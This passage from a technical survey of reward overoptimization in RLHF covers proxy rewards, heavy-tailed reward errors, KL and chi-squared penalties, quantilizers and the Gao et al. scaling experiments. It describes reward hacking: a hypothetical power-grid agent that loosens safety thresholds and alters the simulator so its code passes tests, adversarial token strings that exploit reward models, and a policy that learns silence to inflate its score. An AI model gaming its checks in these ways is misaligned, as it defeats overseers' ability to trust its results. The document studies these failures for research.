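Diminishing returns explain why the benefits of optimization slow down, but not why they decline. Mroueh gets a decline by also assuming that the proxy overestimates the true reward by more as the policy drifts. The limit on the true gain then becomes the square-root term minus a term proportional to a divergence. This limit rises and then falls, as it should, but the assumption already contains most of what needed explaining, and it leaves open where such an overestimate would come from.

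### Features the reward leaves out

A reward can be flawed because it covers only some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valued attributes and limited resources. The designer gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine moves resources toward those.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with little of either.

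| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The resources an attribute requires grow with its square, so at first, moving a unit of resources from diversity to revenue adds seven times as much utility as it removes. By the second row the gain and loss are equal, and every later move lowers utility while still raising the proxy.

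The last row is only mildly worse than the start because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute leaves utility below any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their proof assumes, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable.

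They also prove that if the proxy counts the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources, and the machine wastes nothing, then every increase in the proxy within some region around the starting point also increases utility. Without the condition about waste, this guarantee fails. The machine could severely reduce well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

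They consider two remedies, both similar to methods used in RLHF. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. This prevents the decline, but in the table it also prevents the improvement, since all the resources for more revenue had to come from diversity and well-being. The second is to let people revise the proxy at intervals so that it always includes whatever matters most at the time. True utility then keeps rising as long as the machine changes things slowly enough between revisions. This result supports the fresh-feedback explanation as much as the weak-optimization one.

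The theoretical model only partly fits language models, because the attributes of an answer don't always compete. In a reply of fixed length, more reassurance leaves less room for caveats, and labelers in a hurry may notice only the reassurance. But training can also make an answer both clearer and more accurate. The decline depends entirely on scarcity, the assumption that made Marks and Christiano uneasy about the example with three submodules. Leaving a feature out of the reward does no harm if improving the rewarded features doesn't reduce it.

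A decline can also occur without scarcity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward function that mistakenly gives a small reward for something people want only as a means. In its main example, a goal is worth a large reward M, but an agent that pursues it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate step earns an average of M/20, which is more than the goal earns on average when the wait is included. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore never leaves the intermediate step. The small error becomes serious because the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly, so the example applies more to agents working over many steps than to single answers.

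### When a capable agent does worse than a weak one

These models show that true value can fall, but not how good a reward would have to be to prevent it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a way to distinguish a catastrophe from a disappointing result. Earlier that year, the same researchers proved a theorem about how a flawed reward can lead to catastrophe, which is probably the closest thing to a formal version of the weak-optimization account.

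The theorem concerns *consequentialist objectives*, which score outcomes regardless of how an agent brings them about. Suppose an agent maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

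The argument compares the agent with two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the most a designer can expect from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. The *primordial value* is what an agent with complete knowledge of the environment achieves when its reward carries no information about preferences. The theorem matters when the contemporary value is higher. This is plausible because people have arranged the world to suit themselves, and a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange it, while a clumsy agent mostly leaves it alone.

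The main result is a lower limit on how much a reward must "know" about the true reward for a fully capable agent to reach a required value v:

information ≥ (1/a) · D(v, u)

Here u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The number a measures attainability. For each outcome, we average the chance that an agent with complete knowledge could bring it about, across all the environments the designer thinks possible, and a is the largest of these averages.

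A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Outcomes are either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and each is independently good with probability 1%. Only one outcome in a million is attainable in the actual environment. But 90% of policies lead to good outcomes, so an agent that picks a policy at random, without knowing the environment, scores 0.9 on average. An agent with full knowledge and an uninformative reward picks the attainable outcome its reward ranks highest, which is good 1% of the time.

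Suppose all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so a good outcome must have the highest reward in nearly every group. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 90% takes at least 5.5 bits per group. The groups are independent, so information about one doesn't help with another, and the total is at least 5.5 million bits. Because D is convex, uneven success across groups takes at least as much information as even success at the same average rate, so concentrating on some groups doesn't reduce the total.

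We can treat the groups as prompts, since a policy can only answer the prompt it receives. The reward model then has to rank a good answer first for every prompt the policy might receive. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits, so the full set contains at most about 610,000 bits, far fewer than a million unrelated prompts would require.

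### Goldilocks' Law

With too little information, then, a fully capable agent can do worse than one acting blindly. The companion result, Goldilocks' Law, is that a suitably limited agent can still beat the starting point. This agent maximizes the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from a starting distribution over policies. That distribution is uniform over the policies that look best to someone with no knowledge of the environment or of preferences. If some of those policies may be better than others, then for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget, combined with some level of optimization pressure, beats the contemporary value.

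The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a very small positive factor, plus independent noise. Reducing the factor makes the proxy's information about the true reward as small as one likes. By the covariance rule, true value initially rises at a rate equal to this factor times the variance of true value among the starting policies. Both are positive, so the first small step of optimization helps.

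The theorem seems to contradict the first model, where a proxy made of signal plus independent noise could never cause a decline. In the theorem, an unlimited agent may bring about a catastrophe with such a proxy. The results differ because the noise is independent in different ways. In the first model, the errors had the same distribution at every level of quality among the reference model's answers. In the theorem, each *outcome* gets one draw of noise, regardless of how likely it is.

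Suppose the reference model gives one good answer, with a value of 1, 90% of the time. The other 10% is spread over a thousand bad answers, each with a value of 0. Each answer's score is its value plus an independent draw of noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a thousand bad answers, the highest score among them will typically be more than 3, so the good answer gets the top score only about 2% of the time. An optimizer that always finds the top-scoring answer therefore lowers the average value from 0.9 to about 0.02, even though the noise was not biased toward bad answers.

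This seems a better picture of a reward model than the first one. The strange answers a policy could write vastly outnumber the ordinary ones, so even with unbiased errors, an extreme score is more likely to go to a strange answer. A KL penalty helps because each of the thousand answers is rare, so moving the whole policy onto one of them would require a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

### How much of this carries over to RLHF

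Goldilocks' Law shows that weak optimization *can* work with a very poor reward, but not that this is why RLHF works. Its proxy contains a small amount of the true reward by construction, whereas a learned reward model might not be positively correlated with quality on the answers that matter. The law also doesn't determine where the peak lies or how high it is, and with a tiny information budget the guaranteed gain may be tiny too.

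A more serious problem with the lower limit on information is that it assumes rewards are independent across outcomes. Under that assumption, a reward model would learn nothing about cake from comparisons about bread, and real reward models generalize better than that. A second version of the theorem allows generalization, but only within fixed groups whose outcomes all have the same reward, so learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. The formula stays the same, except that *a* now measures how attainable the most attainable group is.

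The researchers expect this to change little because they think similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, either everything in a group is attainable or nothing is. But broad groups are usually easier to reach than any single member. For example, an agent can nearly always stop, change nothing and report that it couldn't finish. If even one group like that is always attainable, a equals 1 and the requirement in the toy case drops from 5.5 million bits to 5.5. The lower limit then no longer proves that a designer needs millions of bits, though a few bits may not be enough.

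Their estimate for realistic tasks looks too high for a related reason. They suggest that describing one full outcome might take terabytes, and that a reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the information needed to single out *some* safe outcome. If one in every 2^1,000 possible futures is safe, that takes about 1,000 bits, no matter how long a complete description of the future would be.

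Much of the information may also come from pretraining. The limit applies to everything that connects the proxy with the true reward, whatever the source, and a reward model starts out with whatever pretraining taught it about human values. This doesn't refute the theorem, but it does mean that counting preference labels greatly understates what a reward model could know. (Bounds that depend on the amount of preference data raise a separate question, about how well the comparisons pin down the score.)

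The reference values have also changed. Marklund and colleagues now call an earlier definition problematic. That definition, much like the primordial value, was the return of a maximally competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Whether that return is catastrophic depends on what such an agent would do, which isn't obvious. They replace it with the *baseline value*, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent, and the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events that is independent of people's preferences and has the simplest possible description.

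Performance is then η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In one example, on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of this comes from the good state people have already created and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. In another example, set in Minecraft, people have spent a long time building a city, and the orthogonal value is roughly that of replacing the city with random blocks or empty air.

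This defines catastrophe more clearly, but it offers no new proof that optimizing a flawed reward leads to one. Its standard also differs from the one RLHF has to meet. A chat model could be far better than no model at all but worse than its reference model, and that would be a failure of RLHF but not a catastrophe.

The theorem also describes an agent that maximizes its reward while it acts. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which may not be maximizing anything. The researchers acknowledge this gap and do not settle when such models are safe.

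## Theory: what staying close to the reference model does and does not guarantee

The weak-optimization argument relies on the restraints to keep a policy's answers in the range that the reward model judges accurately. For best-of-n with a small n, we can prove something close to this. The KL penalty and early stopping, which restrain reinforcement learning, have a much weaker guarantee.

### A limit on how much likelier any answer can become

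Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n samples. If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is at most np, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. In the bread example, the showy answer rose from 1% to 3.9% at n = 4, just under the 4% limit. The expected amount of any harm therefore rises by a factor of at most n. This holds whatever scores the reward model gives, and it covers harms that nobody has thought of.

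Treating the reward model's squared error as the harm shows how far the limit supports the weak-optimization account. The typical (root-mean-square) error grows by at most a factor of √n. If scores are typically off by 0.1 points on the reference model's answers, they are typically off by at most 0.4 points on the answers that best-of-16 selects. At n = 10,000 the limit is 10 points, which may offer no protection.

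Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a similar limit as a design for safer agents. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely, so expected harm rises by at most the same factor. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked. No other rule that respects this limit for every possible harm achieves more expected utility, because when each action's probability is capped, the best plan is to raise the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions to the maximum first.

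The limit only caps how much more likely an answer becomes than it was under the reference model, so it does little about faults that are already common. If the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, best-of-10 could flatter about 65% of the time, and a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% could flatter every time, without breaking the limit. The limit also loosens over repeated choices, because the factors multiply. An agent that takes the best of 4 options at each of 20 steps could make some sequence of actions about a trillion times as likely as it was under the reference model. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

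### KL divergence is an average

KL divergence averages, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, so a huge ratio on an answer the policy rarely gives adds very little. Suppose the reference model gives some kind of answer once in a million times. A policy one nat away could give it about 9.5% of the time, and a policy ten nats away about 76% of the time. Best-of-n reaches those distances at roughly n = 6 and n = 60,000, but gives that kind of answer at most 6 times in a million and 6% of the time, respectively.

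LawrenceC's example, with a million normal sentences scored from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence scored 100,000, shows how an optimizer could use this. Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that it writes the adversarial sentence once in a thousand times. Its divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

The average score rises from about 50 to about 150, higher than any normal sentence scores, even though 999 of every 1,000 answers are no better than before. Using the same 0.006 nats to choose better normal sentences could have raised the average by only about 3 points.

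### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as small as you like.

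The proof constructs a policy that exceeds a high score threshold t with probability c/t, which raises the average score by at least about c. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about c/t times the log of how rare such scores were under the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy exceeds it 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the policy exceeds it once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats at every high threshold, because higher scores would become rare too quickly for a higher threshold to reduce it.

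Suppose the score is true value plus error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. As the divergence shrinks toward zero, the score can still rise without limit, but the change in average true value must also shrink toward zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The term refers to optimization failing to improve the answers, which remain about as good as the reference model's.

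By contrast, if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, average true value under the best policy rises without limit as the penalty loosens. This fits the earlier result that independent noise slows improvement but never reverses it.

That result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, but its scores for the rest carry noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Still, almost every answer that scores above 5 is a mediocre one with large positive noise, and the average quality of the top scorers never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. (The paper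 puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better answers within the noisy range need less noise to reach a high score.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies the possible effects by strength.

Filtering can also fail. Suppose a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of true value but has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the surviving answers falls back to the reference model's average, because a very high score, such as 1,000, is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent answer. So davidad's claim that filtering preserves the link between sounding good and being good fails under errors of this kind, at least when the filter is very strict.

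The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference model, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Training has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. A run of two million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would produce the adversarial sentence about twice, and a score of 100,000 would stand out in the logs. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that under an ordinary penalty, score and divergence will probably both grow, which would allow true value to grow too.

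They are more pessimistic about holding divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Once a policy earns most of its reward from rare, extreme errors, it can move to more extreme errors and stay at the target by producing either the errors or its good answers less often. It loses less reward by giving up good answers. This is an informal argument from a toy model, but it suggests that a fixed distance is not a safeguard by itself.

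A simple fix is to bound the reward. If the developer caps scores at 100, writing the adversarial sentence one time in a thousand adds only 0.05 points to the average. But a cap also hides real differences. A trading agent with bounded rewards, for example, would have no incentive to distinguish large gains or losses from much larger ones.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

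Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. The adversarial sentence in LawrenceC's example would have about a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 draws, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best string scored 2.24, while the Llama model's own texts averaged 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never write that string. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points. Conditioning on high scores would gain far more at the same distance.

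This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a problem for those two models, but weaker evidence about others. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

A more recent attack, described by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, had more success. They trained a small model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token patterns that need not make sense as language. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail. As divergence increased, the target reward model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. The setup was artificial because the target model received only the response tokens, not the prompt, but the result shows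 that optimization can produce heavy tails that ordinary sampling wouldn't reveal.

Light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not cause overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the features which earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success, and I think they are right. If a small KL divergence protects quality only when the reward model makes no extreme errors that the policy can easily reach, then the reward model is also part of the reason RLHF works.

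### When the reference model is an imitation

A quantilizer starts from a distribution that its designer trusts, whereas RLHF starts from a language model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to such a model and still behave very differently from the people it predicts.

The argument starts from the fact that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose a doctor never recommends a dangerous dose, and a model trained on the doctor's notes recommends it once in 10,000 replies. The doctor's divergence from the model is only 0.0001 nats, and a policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model. But the policy's divergence from the doctor is infinite, because the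 policy sometimes recommends the dose and the doctor never does.

Their main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable way a person might behave and gives more weight to behavior with a shorter program. The theorem shows that, however many trusted actions the imitator has learned from, once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward from then on while staying close to the imitator. The policy's divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the new event and the level of reward sought (the last calculated from the imitator's predictions so far), plus a small constant.

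Suppose one of the imitator's hypotheses is that a person behaves normally until the first snowfall in July and maximizes reward ever after. Before any such snowfall, this hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the hypothesis that the person always behaves normally, so no amount of data from that period can count against it. If the extra clause takes 30 bits to write down, the imitator gives the hypothesis about a billionth of the weight of the normal one. When the snow comes, a policy can switch to maximizing reward, and this adds at most about 30 bits (21 nats) to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

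More training data barely helps. It affects the limit only because simple events gradually stop being new as the imitator sees more data. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This result is alarming if high reward is a sign of bad behavior, which they assume is often true of very capable agents.

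The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral model was both the student and the reference model. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate classifier judged the reply to be. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it was either too weak to matter once the policy found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the policy never improved. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence from the reference model could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats, in each 256-token conversation.

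The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to send an empty reply, which scored a neutral 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. Most of its divergence from the reference model came in its first few replies, because after several empty turns more silence was likely under the reference model too. GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, judged the reference model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time.

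With a budget of 10 nats, a policy could always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's apologies with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. When they gave the policy longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but silence became no rarer at 10 nats and more common at 20. A policy can therefore behave very differently from the reference model even when the average divergence per token is small.

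The experiment confirms one part of the argument, that simple but unlikely behavior takes little divergence from the reference model. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because its policy had learned too little. The reward was crude, and a reward model trained on human preferences would probably score silence badly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF fails at 10 nats. But 10 nats, the higher of the two targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, is enough divergence for an optimizer to ruin a conversation if the reward favors it.

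### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a *pessimistic imitator*. It keeps the hypotheses about its human teacher that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if the teacher never falls silent under one plausible hypothesis, the imitator gives silence probability zero. Wherever the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

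This restores the missing guarantee. As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. The designer can make the set as likely as desired to contain the true description, provided it was one of the imitator's initial candidates. A larger set is safer but leads to more requests for help. These requests become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total.

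Nobody knows how to build this for a language model. The exact method is intractable, and the researchers are reluctant to endorse approximating it with a handful of models where mistakes could be catastrophic. Even a working version would give up some performance, because staying close to what people might do rules out strategies better than any person's.

### Other measures of closeness

Another approach is to keep the reference model and change the measure of distance. *Rényi divergence* is a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

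D_α = log(average of ratio^(α−1)) / (α − 1)

Here the ratio is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and the average is over the policy's answers. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL divergence. At α = 2, it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² (*chi-squared divergence*) is the average ratio minus one. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps.

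The choice matters most for rare answers. The table compares two policies in LawrenceC's example, one that draws at random from the top-scoring half of the sentences and one that writes the adversarial sentence one time in a thousand.

| Policy | KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Log of largest ratio | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of sentences | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 75 |
| Adversarial sentence once in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 150 |

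The second policy is over a hundred times closer to the reference model than the first when measured by KL divergence. The two are equally far from it at α = 2, and the second is ten times further away when measured by the largest ratio.

Chi-squared divergence also changes the best policy. The KL penalty weights an answer by exp(r/β), while a chi-squared limit weights it by how far its score exceeds a cutoff and drops any answer below the cutoff. With a cutoff of zero, the adversarial sentence makes up only 0.2% of the output and the average score of the other sentences rises from 50 to 67, a combination that no KL penalty can achieve in this example.

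The bread example shows a similar improvement. With a cutoff of zero, the policy gives the useful answer 88% of the time and the showy one 12%, for an average true worth of 0.76, compared with about 0.32 under the best KL penalty. But as the cutoff rises from 0 toward 1, the policy shifts to the showy answer and average true worth falls toward −1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. Let r be the correlation between score and true value among the reference model's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that quantity under the reference model. Then

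true gain ≥ (1/r) · (score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The score is the sum of a part proportional to true value and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The average of the remainder can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) standard deviations of the score, where r is the correlation between the score and true value and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Any gain beyond that must come from true value. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 4, a score gain above 1.6 standard deviations proves that the answers have improved. The guarantee requires finite variances, but not independence or light tails. However, a developer has to know r to use it, and the score may never rise enough to prove an improvement.

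In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training it without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less in practice than the worked examples suggest, at least when the researchers could tune the penalty against the true reward.

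In tasks with many steps, changing what the penalty compares had a larger effect. The usual penalty compares only the actions that the policy and the reference policy choose in each situation. The alternative compares their *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly too little insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, whichever divergence the researchers used, while penalizing differences in occupancy cut the losses by about a third. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the change matters mainly for agents.

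Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits how far the score can rise, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. This doesn't guarantee better answers. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, quality rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty but leveled off under Rényi penalties. However, they used the same β throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so some of the benefit may have come from the stronger penalty that higher orders imposed.

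Similar work covers training directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization in this setting and proposes a chi-squared version with guarantees.

Chi-squared limits can also improve on best-of-n, whose own limit loosens as n grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical point. On grade-school math problems, they observed accuracy rise and then fall as n grew. Their alternative draws many answers but accepts them in proportions that respect a chi-squared penalty, so extra samples beyond a certain point do no harm.

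Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly defend best-of-n, noting that with a well-chosen n it mostly did better than the chi-squared method in the earlier experiments. They also judge a policy by how often its answers beat the reference model's, instead of by average true reward. By that measure, if the reward model ranks most pairs of ordinary answers correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, while the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse. Too large an n still causes overoptimization. Their remedy is a softer version of the quantilizer's cap, a penalty on any probability that a policy gives an answer beyond a fixed multiple of the reference model's.

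The two papers disagree mainly about whether the size of a difference in reward means anything. Unlike best-of-n, a chi-squared penalty depends on the size of the differences between the answers' scores. People's choices between pairs of answers reveal the size of those differences only if something like the Bradley-Terry formula is correct.

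## Experiments with a model as the judge

In theory, quality can rise and then fall as optimization grows stronger, but the theory doesn't predict where the peak is for a real reward model. Finding it with human judges would take a great many judgments at each of many levels of optimization, because quality differs only slightly between neighboring levels. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large reward model as the judge, and several later experiments follow their design.

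### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they call the *gold* reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and measured how the gold reward changed. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few had 6 billion.

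In this design, the gold reward is by definition what the proxy should have learned, so a gap between the two comes from the proxy's limited size and training data, not from uncertainty about what people want.

### The two curves

With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in average gold reward then followed

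best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method and reward model. (Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but β already stands for the penalty coefficient here.) The researchers found both formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them. But after they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

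The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). The gain is back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance in d and therefore four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain there is b · d. It is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in KL divergence.

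The formulas also show how much a developer loses by missing the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

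In these experiments, the peak is broad enough that the restraints don't have to be set precisely. A developer who stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence still gets at least three-quarters of the available gain, so weak optimization is enough for most of the benefit.

A developer could go much too far more easily with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Suppose best-of-n gives its largest gain at n = 1,000. Taking the best of 11 answers gives about 75% of that gain, and taking the best of 370,000 gives 83%. Losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples per prompt, so it is unlikely to happen. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. A developer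 therefore has to stop the run before then, which fits Karpathy's account of why developers end RLHF training when they do.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap between a and the slope of the proxy's own score comes from independent noise, which slows improvement without reversing it. They attribute b mostly to extremal failure.

Theory also gives a reason to expect something like the best-of-n formula at small distances. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) study the policies that solve the penalized objective as the penalty loosens. They prove that the gain near the starting point is the sum of a term proportional to d and a term proportional to d². The first term equals the square-root limit σ√(2K) multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. The second can be negative, but Choi and colleagues stress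 that this only means the gain is starting to level off. It doesn't predict a collapse. They tested the formula only up to 0.1 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has no such theoretical support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it probably fails near the starting point.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model moved the peak further out and made it higher. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for reward models of every size, so only b changed, and it fell smoothly as the models grew. Because b is inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, a small decrease in b moves the peak much further out. If a/b is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Cutting b by a fifth moves the peak to 20 nats, but raises the peak gain by only about a third.

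More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Repeating the same data barely helped. Proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686 on a measure of error where guessing scores 0.693, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered this only to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave substantially better policies.

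Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. If the result held generally, developers could train more capable policies against the same reward model without tightening the restraints, but a comparison of two policy sizes from the GPT-3 era is weak evidence that it does.

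### What the penalty added

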